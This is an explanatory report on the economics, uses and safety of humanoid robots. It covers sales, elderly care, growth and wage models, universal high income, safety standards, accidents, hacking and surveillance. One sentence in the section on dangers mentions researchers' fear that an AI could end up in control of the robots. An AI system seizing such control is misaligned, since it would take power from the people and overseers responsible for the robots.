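The spending would also be concentrated near the end of the ten years. If sales grew steadily, customers would buy 606 million robots in 2036 for about $12 trillion. That is more than four times what the world spends on cars in a year, and about 40 per cent of its current annual investment, including houses, roads and factories.

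Even so, the total is not absurd. The world already has more than a billion cars, and most cost at least as much as Musk's robot would. A robot that saved its owner $10,000 a year would pay for itself in two years, and banks would readily lend the money to buy it. But it took many decades to reach a billion cars, and buyers knew from the start what they would use a car for.

### Orders, pilots and working robots

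Agility's sales are tiny compared with its orders. It sold $1.8 million worth of robots and services in 2025, nearly two-thirds of it to its investors and other related parties. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $174,362 and it sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies.

Agility also advertises more than $300 million in "committed" orders. GeekWire reported that these come from a three-year contract with one unnamed customer for 1,000 robots, and that they depend on Agility reaching certain milestones. The customer also receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service, so Agility is in effect paying the customer to take them.

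GXO, at least, plans to put Digit into two more warehouses in early 2027. It has also signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, and it has an agreement with a third maker. GXO seems to expect humanoids to become useful without knowing which maker's robots will.

Other makers report large numbers of pre-orders. *34,000 Pre-Orders, $2.4 Billion Pipeline* (Koetsier, 2026) described a European start-up, founded in May 2024, with pre-orders for twice as many robots as the whole industry installed in 2025, by Counterpoint's count. The orders average about $71,000 per robot. Pre-orders are usually easy to cancel, so they are better evidence of curiosity than of demand.

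Chinese makers have much larger real sales. AgiBot's revenue was close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, nearly twice its total for 2025, Global Times reported. But part of this demand comes from the state. Many of the orders in 2025 came from state-owned companies, for power plants, data centres and entertainment, according to Morgan Stanley, as AsiaOne reported. The government also wants more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China targets 10,000 commercially deployed humanoid robots by end-2026* (2026).

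It is unclear how many of the robots already sold do useful work. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that only a few thousand were working. Helen Fang of the bank HSBC is more optimistic about China and attributes half of demand there to factories. Her figure is far above Counterpoint's worldwide figure of 13 per cent for manufacturing, and may include robots that factories are only testing.

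Not all companies that sell humanoids are planning for the growth Musk predicts. Agility told investors it could have up to 25,000 of its newest Digit robots in service in 2035 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Reaching a billion would take 40,000 fleets of that size.

### Robots for the home

1X's NEO is one of the first humanoids on sale for housework. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X planned to start delivering it to American homes in late 2026. Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that a buyer could reserve one with a $200 deposit. In October, the Russian technology magazine Computerra wrote that an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset still controlled NEO as it worked.

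Humanoid robots' hardware is more advanced than their software. NEO's hands are water-resistant and can sense touch and limit their force, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) concluded that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Figure's robots have the same problem and failed at nearly half of their chores in unfamiliar homes.

Remote control is expensive unless the operator's wage is low. At $26 an hour, NEO's whole monthly fee would pay for 19 hours of an operator's time. At $2 an hour, it would pay for about 250 hours. A company that hired operators in poorer countries could therefore run a decent cleaning business with robots that can do very little by themselves.

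A fully autonomous NEO would be easier to justify. The subscription costs about $6,000 a year, so a household that valued its time at $30 an hour would need the robot to save it about four hours a week. Speed matters much less than in a warehouse, since the laundry can take all afternoon, but mistakes matter more because no supervisor is nearby if the robot drops a pan.

UBTech's U1 is a lifelike, full-size companion robot. The company announced 11,000 orders before the first deliveries, according to TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026), and more than 13,300 soon afterwards. Even at the lowest price, those orders would be worth about 1.6 billion yuan, compared with UBTech's total revenue of 2 billion yuan in 2025. If they turn into sales, they will show that some people will pay a lot for a robot that keeps them company.

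Homes could also share robots. A content creator in Beijing recently tried a cleaning service that uses a robot with mechanical arms, AsiaOne reported. Sharing would let families who cannot spend $20,000 use robots, but one robot that cleans ten homes a week turns ten possible sales into one.

### Care of the elderly

Musk often says that people will want a robot to look after their parents. The United Nations expects about 265 million people to be aged 80 or over by the mid-2030s. A robot for each of them would account for about a quarter of Musk's billion.

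Families and governments might pay well for robots that help older people stay at home. A place in a US nursing home costs more than $100,000 a year, so a $20,000 robot would pay for itself if it delayed someone's move there by about ten weeks.

But some care work is physically very demanding. A robot that fetches medicine or picks things up off the floor could be useful fairly soon. Lifting a frail person out of a bath is much harder, because the robot has to support most of an adult's weight, sense when the person is in pain and never fall over. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the Associated Press that robots had "a long way to go" before people would feel comfortable leaving the elderly or children in their care.

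Japan has tried care robots for longer than any other country, with disappointing results. The anthropologist James Wright studied a Japanese nursing home for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). He found that staff stopped using a lifting machine within days because wheeling it between rooms took too long. A humanoid could avoid that particular problem by walking between rooms itself.

Many people are also reluctant. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 59 per cent of American adults were not interested in a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative. About half said they would feel better about the idea if a human operator monitored the robot at all times. The survey is old, and respondents were judging a machine that did not exist, so attitudes could change quickly once people see robots working in their neighbours' homes.

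### Does the robot need a human shape?

Stairs, door handles, shelves and hand tools all suit a body of roughly human size with two hands. Buyers could therefore use a humanoid in their existing buildings without rebuilding them, and could give the robot another job when the first one ended. It can also learn more directly from videos of people than a machine with a very different body can.

Another argument for humanoids is that they could be made in larger numbers. A machine that only unloads lorries might sell a few thousand units, while a humanoid that could do hundreds of jobs might sell millions. If costs fall by a quarter with every doubling of output, the humanoid could end up cheaper than a much simpler specialised robot. Smartphones replaced cheap cameras and music players in a similar way.

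However, most of the commercial work humanoids do today barely needs a human body. In Flowery Branch, Digit lifts crates off wheeled robots and puts them on conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). An arm bolted to the floor could presumably do much of that without having to balance. Digit has birdlike legs and clawlike grippers, and O'Brien quotes its co-inventor Jonathan Hurst as saying, "we've never set out to build a machine that looks like a person."

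Wheels are cheaper than legs and use less energy, and a robot on wheels does not fall over when the power fails. AgiBot's G2 factory robot has a torso and two arms on a wheeled base. Legs are worth the extra cost mainly where there are stairs or rough ground, so they may be more useful in homes than in factories.

The AI that would make humanoids useful also works in simpler robots, which weakens the case for buying humanoids. Industrial arms used to be inflexible because engineers had to program every movement. A vision-language-action model now lets a pair of arms on a table fold laundry or pack boxes, so a buyer can get much of a humanoid's flexibility without paying for legs.

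Sales of industrial robots are a useful benchmark. Factories had 5 million of these robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). IFR expects 806,000 installations in 2029, fewer than the roughly 900,000 humanoids the world would need to make that year on a steady path to a billion. Yet industrial robots are not expensive. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) valued a year's installations at $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 for each of the 542,000 robots installed in 2024.

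Employers can already buy a robot arm for about the price Musk promises for a humanoid, and they buy well under a million a year. Safety fences, programming and other set-up work often cost more than the arm, and a humanoid that learned its job by watching would avoid some of that expense. But a low price will not create demand for hundreds of millions of humanoids unless they can do far more than an arm can.

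Households buy many more robots, though much simpler ones. Consumers bought almost 34.2 million in 2025, mostly for domestic chores, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). In the same release, the federation attributed the slow adoption of humanoids partly to "the lack of a strong business case, particularly in industrial settings". The federation is not neutral, but GXO's experience so far is consistent with this explanation.

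### Warnings of overinvestment

In 2025 the Chinese government publicly warned robot makers of a possible bubble. On 28 August 2026 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, urged them to avoid blind expansion and a herd mentality, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality* (2026).

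Yicai's Chinese report of the same briefing describes plans for training sites where robots would practise in realistic settings, and for getting more industries to open their workplaces to trials, so the agency was not telling companies to stop. It seems concerned that too many of them are making the same thing. China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025. By Counterpoint's count, companies outside the five largest shipped only about 2,600 robots in the first half of 2026, or roughly 20 for each of the other Chinese makers.

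Investors disagree about what these companies are worth. Unitree's shares closed 460 per cent above their offer price on their first day in Shanghai, according to Crowe. Agility joined the American stock market by merging with a listed shell company. The shell company's shareholders could take their money back instead of investing in Agility, and 钛媒体 reported that they withdrew more than 60 per cent of it. Shareholders often do this in such deals, so the withdrawals are weak evidence of doubts about humanoids in particular. The remaining investors still valued Agility at about 1,400 times its 2025 revenue.

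A glut of robots might help Musk's forecast come true, because makers with too much capacity cut prices, and cheap robots could be put to uses that expensive ones could not. Chinese overinvestment in solar panels had this effect. A crash that scared off investors would do much more harm, given his ten-year timetable. If worldwide sales stayed at 55,000 a year through 2028, they would have to grow 3.25-fold every year after that, instead of 2.54-fold, to reach a billion robots by the end of 2036.

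## What would a billion robots do to output, jobs and incomes?

A billion humanoid robots could do as much work as everyone now employed, if they matched a person's speed and stopped only to charge. The world economy might then double, provided buildings, machines and power stations expanded too. Musk has spoken of a tenfold increase, which would take far more than a billion robots or a huge investment in the equipment around them. Pay would probably fall in any job a robot could do as well as a person, so many people's incomes would depend on who owned the robots and how governments taxed the owners.

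### Does a robot do the work of five people?

Musk's claim that each robot will produce five times as much as a human worker is mostly a claim about working hours. A robot that never stopped would work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour week, and would need to be only 19 per cent faster than a person to do the work of five. Compared with a full-time employee who works 1,800 hours a year after holidays and sick leave, it would work 4.9 times as long, which may be where Musk's figure comes from.

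In practice robots have to stop. A worker-equivalent is the output of one full-time human worker, and a robot's output in these units is:

worker-equivalents = hours worked per week × speed compared with a person ÷ 40

A robot that charges for an hour after every five hours of work spends a sixth of its time charging. The table below is based on that schedule and on the assumption that repairs take a tenth of the remaining time. Its last column compares a billion such robots with the roughly 3.5 billion people who have jobs.

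| How the robot works | Hours a week | Speed compared with a person | Worker-equivalents per robot | Work of a billion robots compared with all human workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stops | 168 | 100% | 4.2 | 120% |
| Stops to charge | 140 | 100% | 3.5 | 100% |
| Stops for charging and repairs | 126 | 100% | 3.2 | 90% |
| Same, slightly slower | 126 | 80% | 2.5 | 72% |
| Same, half speed | 126 | 50% | 1.6 | 45% |
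| Two shifts, five days a week | 80 | 100% | 2.0 | 57% |
| Four hours of housework a day | 28 | 50% | 0.35 | 10% |

Charging time is the easiest loss to avoid, because a robot can swap batteries instead. Slow work reduces output much more. Many jobs also provide little work at night. A restaurant has no customers at four in the morning, and a household robot has little to do while the family sleeps. Musk expects many robots to work in homes, so the average robot would get much less done than a good factory robot.

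If Musk is right that each robot could do the work of five people, a billion robots would do the work of 5 billion. His claim that they would out-produce humanity requires an average of only 3.5. But even that would require robots to work at human speed for 20 hours a day, seven days a week, and no humanoid has come close to doing so for a year.

### What Musk predicts for the world economy

Musk's G20 figure of 20 to 30 per cent for AI alone is a total increase in the size of the economy. He also gave it as $20 trillion to $30 trillion, which is 20 to 30 per cent of $100 trillion, slightly less than the world now produces in a year. But Bernama's *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct* (2026), a Malaysian news agency report, called it "global economic growth of up to 30 per cent", which sounds like a yearly rate. An economy that grew by 20 to 30 per cent every year would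 be six to 14 times as large after ten years.

Accounts also differ on what Musk expected robots to increase tenfold. The Standard applies the figure only to the gain from AI, while InternetUA and *AI+機械人丨馬斯克料全球經濟增長逾10倍 機械人生產力是人類5倍*, from the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, apply it to the whole economy. He probably meant the whole economy. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as telling an investment forum in Saudi Arabia that the world could have "an economy ten times the size of the current global economy".

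| Forecast | Size of the economy compared with today | Growth per year if it took ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, widespread use of AI | 1.07 times | 0.7% |
| Musk, AI alone | 1.2 to 1.3 times | 1.8–2.7% |
| Musk, AI and robots, as The Standard reported it | 3 to 4 times | 12–15% |
| Musk, AI and robots, as InternetUA and 信報 reported it | 10 times | 26% |

The Goldman Sachs estimate comes from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper that compares growth scenarios. Both the estimate and Musk's figures are for gains from AI and robots, so ordinary growth would be additional.

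If each robot produced as much as five average human workers do now, a billion robots would add the equivalent of 5 billion workers to the existing 3.5 billion, multiplying output by about 2.4. A tenfold increase would take about 6.3 billion robots, a number that Musk's forecast on Chinese television implies for around 2040.

Musk could get there with a billion robots if they were as productive as American workers, who each produce about $190,000 a year, compared with a world average of about $34,000. A billion robots on continuous shifts could do the work of 5 billion people. At the American figure, they would produce $950 trillion a year, and the world economy would be about nine times its present size. However, American workers produce so much partly because each has roughly $300,000 worth of buildings, machinery and infrastructure to work with. If each robot needed one person's share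 of that equipment to do five people's work, equipping a billion robots would cost about $300 trillion, or two and a half years of world output. The robots themselves would cost only $20 trillion at the price Musk wants.

### Why output would not keep pace with the robots

In Musk's formula from Davos, doubling the number of robots doubles output only if average output per robot stays the same. Economists would expect that average to fall as the number of robots grows.

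Extra workers add less output when they share the same land and machines. Economists often assume that output rises by about 0.6 per cent for every 1 per cent of extra labour if nothing else changes. With 2.4 times as much labour, output would then rise by about 70 per cent instead of 140. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) similarly argues that once AI can replace human thinking, growth will depend on physical capital, such as machines and buildings. Robots can build more of both, but they can't make more land. Energy might also limit what they produce, because the mines and steelworks they ran would need much more electricity than the robots themselves.

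Things also lose value as they become plentiful. Around 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Today's farmers grow far more food, yet farming has shrunk to about 1 per cent of the economy. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Musk expects so many robots that people will run out of things to ask for. An extra robot would then add almost no value, and the average in his formula would fall with every robot built.

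Economic statistics would also leave out part of the benefit. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, excludes unpaid housework. If a robot saves someone two hours of cleaning a day, GDP includes the robot's sale price or rent, but not the value of the time saved.

### A growth model with weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a model in which the scarcest tasks limit the whole economy. The model treats production as a long list of tasks that either people or machines can do, and companies switch a task to machines when that becomes cheaper. Its important assumption is that doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. For example, unlimited scans don't let a hospital operate on patients without surgeons.

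For one plausible degree of substitution, the model's production rule has a simple form. If output and the amount of each task are multiples of today's level, then:

1 ÷ output = the average, over all tasks, of (1 ÷ amount of that task)

If machines did half of all tasks in unlimited quantity and at no cost, while people did the other half as before, output would only double. Raising it tenfold would require automating 90 per cent of tasks, or about 68 per cent if the displaced workers could move into the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already doing them.

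Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to American data since 1950. They estimated that 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if companies had automated no new tasks after 1950. They used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks companies automated each year, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement". They then used the model to project future growth. If automation continues as it has, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

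Jones argued that AI would add only modestly to growth for a decade or two, even with rapid progress in AI itself, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026). Musk expects a much faster effect.

Critics mostly object to how slowly the model automates the last tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the economy grows by 13 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to expect faster growth. Machines have always needed people to work alongside them, so a shortage of people eventually limited output, but that limit disappears if AI and dextrous robots can replace almost all skilled labour.

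The objection is strong here, because Musk more or less assumes that the weak links will disappear. A billion robots that could do most manual work, together with AI that did most office work, would leave few tasks where people could hold up production. The model is more useful if the robots are less capable than that. A billion machines that could carry crates but couldn't repair a boiler would make crate-carrying very cheap, but the number of plumbers would still limit output.

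Some tasks might stay with people for other reasons. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking machines' work will be the last bottleneck, so essential human oversight could limit growth even if it made up only 1 per cent of the work. Customers may also want a human nurse or priest, however good the robot is.

### What industrial robots did to jobs and wages

*Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is the best-known study of robots and employment. It compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007 and found modest harm to workers. A local slump or labour shortage might affect both robot adoption and employment, so Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and from how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe, where an American slump would have had little influence.

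"Robots and Jobs", a 2020 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. It also estimated that each robot replaced about 3.3 workers, after allowing for the benefit of cheaper goods to the rest of the country.

Studies elsewhere were less discouraging. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, used a similar method for Germany and found that factory jobs disappeared there too, but service jobs made up for them. Many factories kept their existing staff in new roles and hired fewer young people. *Robots at Work* (2018), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, examined 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Total employment did not fall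 significantly, although low-skilled workers' share of it did shrink.

None of these results can be scaled up to a billion humanoids. That would be about 286 robots per thousand workers, and multiplying the American estimate by 286 gives a fall in wages of 120 per cent, which is impossible. Humanoids could also leave displaced workers with fewer alternatives than factory arms do. A welder who lost a job to a robot arm could look for work in a warehouse or a care home, but general-purpose humanoids might already be doing those jobs.

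Workers would have much less time to adjust, too. If robot sales grew by the same percentage each year until a billion had been sold, 606 million would arrive in 2036 alone. If each robot did the work of 2.5 people, those 606 million could do the work of 1.5 billion people, over 40 per cent of everyone employed. But some would do work that nobody does now, such as sitting up at night with an old person who has no carer, so they would not replace anyone.

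### Pay when a robot can do the job

Employers will not pay a person much more than a robot costs for the same work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a model by Restrepo in which wages end up near the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a worker's skill. For manual work, the cost of the robot would matter too. An American warehouse worker who costs $26 an hour would have to accept something near the $4 an hour that a $25,000 robot costs, or find a job robots could not do.

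Those other jobs might pay very well. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation can raise the wages of people who do the remaining scarce tasks, because everything else has become abundant. But if only a few such tasks were left, many people would compete to do them.

Economists have found no single answer. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), a review of this research, describes work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse, depending on how automation proceeds. In one scenario quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, wages collapse and the economy then grows by 18 per cent a year, so fast growth does not guarantee that workers will be better off.

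Musk's own predictions about work have varied. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected work to become optional, like growing vegetables at home, in ten to 20 years. He was more reassuring at the White House on 29 September 2026, saying, "Jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed," according to Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*. He gave the example of the people who once did calculations by hand for banks and scientists.

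Two days after his G20 speech, Musk also predicted that Tesla would have more than 30,000 jobs in Austin by 2028, nearly double the present number. This is compatible with his claims about robots, although Phillips (2026), in *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs*, found the two awkward together. Even on a steady path to a billion robots, makers would have sold only about half a million by the end of 2028, and people would still be building most of them.

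### Universal high income

Musk proposes to make up for lost wages with what he calls "universal high income". A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone that covers basic needs, and Musk thinks robots will produce enough for the payment to be much larger. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in April 2026 he proposed that the US government send people cheques, and that he said this would not cause inflation because the supply of goods would grow faster than the supply of money.

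*Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) reports that Musk repeated the idea in a July interview with *The Economist* but did not say how much people would get, who would qualify or how it would be funded. In the same interview, he predicted that money would not matter by 2036 and that falling prices would be the main economic problem.

Whether the United States could afford such a scheme depends on which of Musk's growth figures comes true. Paying every adult $50,000 a year, for example, would cost about $13 trillion a year, compared with total federal spending of $7 trillion in 2025.

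| Size of the US economy | Share of output needed to pay every adult $50,000 |
|---|---|
| Today's | 42% |
| 25% larger | 34% |
| 3 to 4 times larger | 11–14% |
| 10 times larger | 4% |

Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to the Indian finance ministry, expects AI to create new jobs and wrote that universal high income "will bankrupt any government that attempts it", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. He has a good case about bankruptcy in the first two rows of the table, because governments would have to fund the payments on top of schools, hospitals and defence. But in an economy ten times larger, the payments would take a smaller share of national output than American social security pensions do now.

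Musk's claim about inflation depends on the same figures. If the government created money for the payments and total spending rose by 40 per cent while output rose by 25 per cent, prices would rise by about 12 per cent. If output instead rose tenfold, prices would fall steeply. Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, called Musk's prediction possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking", although he has long supported basic income. The prices of different goods would also change by different amounts. Robots could make furniture very cheap, but people with bigger incomes would still bid against each other for houses near the sea.

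### Who would own the robots?

Musk expects the gains to spread without much help. At Davos he argued that AI companies will seek as many customers as they can and that AI keeps getting cheaper. Such competition would pass much of the benefit to buyers through low prices, as it did with computers, but low prices are of limited use to someone who has lost their whole income.

Owning one robot would not replace a wage for long. While robots are scarce, their owners could earn a great deal. In Binder's example, a robot earns back its cost in about six weeks. Once anyone could buy a robot, competition would push the price of robots' work down towards its cost. If owners then earned 10 per cent a year on their money, a $25,000 robot would bring in $2,500 a year, and a person would need 20 of them to earn $50,000. Most of the profit would go to people who owned robots early, or who owned things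 that stayed scarce, such as land, mines and the companies with the best AI.

The richest tenth of American households now hold nearly 90 per cent of the shares that households own. Musk would gain more than almost anyone, and Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* called the proposal "the least he can do".

Other heads of AI companies have been more specific about where the money would come from. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as suggesting taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains. Sam Altman of OpenAI no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough. He prefers giving citizens a stake in AI through public wealth funds, or a share of computing power.

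A tax can start after the gains appear, but by then the owners will have a lot of money to oppose it. A public fund avoids this problem if it buys shares early, when they are cheap, though it would lose money if the robots failed. The investor Vinod Khosla agreed with Musk that money might not matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

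Cheques from the US Treasury would also reach only about 4 per cent of the world's people. Other governments could tax robots working in their own countries, whoever owned them. But such a tax would not help much in a country like Bangladesh, which earns most of its export income from clothing, if robots in America and Europe started sewing the clothes instead.

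## What are the dangers, and who would control the robots?

The most immediate danger from humanoid robots is that they fall on people or hit them. Standards bodies are still writing safety rules for machines that balance on legs, and the main international draft doesn't cover robots used in homes. A billion robots would also take cameras and microphones into private places, and many could do the work of police and soldiers. Whoever controlled their software would have a great deal of power, whether that was Musk, a Chinese company or a government. Some researchers fear that an AI could end up in control instead.

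### Why an emergency stop is not enough

Someone can safely stop an ordinary industrial robot by pressing a red button, which cuts the power while brakes hold the arm still. A humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall. Locking the joints may not help, because engineers have to assume that a locked pose is unstable too, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE.

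They put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms. If one toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at:

speed = √(3 × gravity × height) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 metres per second

That is about 25 kilometres an hour. A robot that buckled at the knees would land more gently, but it could still trap a toddler underneath.

It is better for a humanoid robot to reach a stable position before stopping. Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, uses sensors to detect people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when someone came round a corner. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), robots with legs are still less predictable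 and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours in customers' buildings, which is too few to show that they are safe. Even if nobody had been hurt, the record would show with 95 per cent confidence only that serious accidents happen less than once every 22,000 hours. A robot working ten hours a day would reach that many hours in six years. The hours from earlier models are also weak evidence of how safe robots are without barriers.

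Safety engineers usually limit how often a protective function, such as an emergency stop, may fail dangerously. For the main safety functions of industrial robots, the usual requirement is less than one such failure per million hours. A billion humanoids working ten hours a day could meet that requirement and still have up to 10,000 failures a day. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires someone to be in the robot's way.

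Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance. A robot can slip on a wet floor even when every part is working, so testers need to know how often it stays upright in particular situations. No standard test for this existed when Prather and Keller wrote.

### The standards for walking robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard for self-balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, in which national standards bodies comment on the text. Novanta, a parts supplier that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timetable from July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. If ISO keeps to it, the standard will appear in mid-2028. If sales grew steadily to a billion robots, makers would sell nearly all of them after that.

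But the standard will apply only in workplaces closed to the public. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft excludes household robots, military robots, and any robot that an operator steers entirely by remote control. A separate second part will cover how to install such robots safely for particular jobs.

For home robots, ISO is revising ISO 13482, an older standard for personal care robots. The proposed revision covers how to identify hazards and assess risks, but it sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Jae-Seong Lee, a South Korean technology policy researcher, considers this a serious problem. A maker could follow the process carefully and still decide how hard its robot may bump into a child.

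Companies may deploy humanoids before the standards are ready. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months. He cited Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in collecting and learning from failures in the field. iMerit would benefit if robot makers bought more data services, but the comparison is reasonable, since a home with pets and clutter is at least as unpredictable as a road.

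### Accidents and lawsuits so far

Few reports describe humanoids injuring people, which is unsurprising because there are fewer than 100,000 humanoids and many are small. In one case reported in June 2026, a Unitree G1 spun round and kicked a child in the stomach at a show in Xinjiang, in western China. The child was not seriously hurt, according to Prada (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*. The G1 weighs only about 32 kilograms, half as much as the average humanoid. Landymore (2026) reported in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* that in August another Chinese robot ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out sparks.

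The most serious allegations come from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. He sued the company in November 2025, saying it had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, reported that Gruendel had warned the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a robot had gashed a steel refrigerator door and that Figure had weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors. Figure told reporters that it had dismissed him for "poor performance" and would disprove his claims in court, according to Notebookcheck.

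A lawsuit over a simpler robot gives an idea of those to come over humanoids. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reported that a parking attendant in Arizona sued the delivery company Starship, alleging that one of its wheeled robots had knocked her over in 2023.

Deaths caused by industrial robots allow a rough estimate of how many people humanoids might kill. Larry Layne, a US government researcher, counted 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces from 1992 to 2017. With perhaps 150,000 robots in use on average, that is about one death a year for every 100,000 robots. At the same rate, a billion humanoids would kill about 10,000 people a year, compared with roughly 1.2 million who die on the world's roads. The number could be much higher, because most of those industrial robots worked behind fences, or lower, because many humanoids are lighter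 and weaker.

### Hacking, privacy and attachment

Someone who hacked a humanoid robot could steal its owner's files, as with a laptop, and could also make the robot unlock the front door. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree robots, including two humanoid models. It let someone nearby take over a robot, which could then infect others within radio range. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems. In the same month, the Spanish company Alias Robotics reported that a Unitree G1 sent data about itself to servers in China every few minutes without notifying its owner.

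Researchers have paid less attention to such flaws than to collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most were about physical safety.

The danger grows with the number of identical robots. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a few hours. If one maker sent a bad update to 100 million humanoids and it made just 1 per cent of them fall over, a million robots would fall on the same day. Makers can reduce this risk by updating a few thousand robots first and waiting before updating the rest.

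Household robots can expose people's private lives even without being hacked. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed people at home, including a woman on the toilet. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that contract workers who labelled the images for AI training had shared some of them in private online groups. iRobot said the testers had agreed to be recorded. A humanoid has a better view than a vacuum cleaner, and a remote operator may be watching live. 1X says that NEO's owners must approve each remote session and can have the software blur people, but an operator still needs to see most of the room to work in it.

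Robots could collect information about visitors and passers-by who have not agreed to it. In Chicago, two lawsuits accuse food delivery companies of using their robots to collect biometric information, such as the measurements that identify a face, according to The Star's *Two class-action lawsuits filed against food delivery robot companies* (2026). A household robot could collect the same information about a neighbour's children.

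The Chinese government is also worried about people becoming too attached to robots. On 2 December 2026 its industry ministry proposed an ethics standard that would bar humanoids from encouraging emotional dependence. Stan (2026) reported in *Humanoid robot ethics standard* that the robots would have to identify themselves as robots for as long as they were on, and have a one-touch switch to turn off their emotional mode. Users would have to agree before any intimate physical contact. The rules would affect companion robots such as UBTech's U1, and UBTech is helping to draft the standard.

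### Robots as guards, police and soldiers

At Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025, Musk suggested giving a free Optimus to people who had committed crimes. The robot would follow them and stop them from committing more crimes, which he considered more humane than prison. The OECD's *Elon Musk Outlines Ambitious AI Robot Plans with Potential Societal Risks*, an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the idea as a hazard because it could lead to surveillance or control of individuals, though it has harmed no one so far.

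Having robots follow offenders instead of imprisoning them has some appeal. A federal prisoner in the United States costs more than $40,000 a year, whereas a $25,000 robot that lasted five years would cost $5,000 a year plus upkeep. But the low price is also a danger, because a government could afford to have robots follow many people it would never have imprisoned and record everyone those people met.

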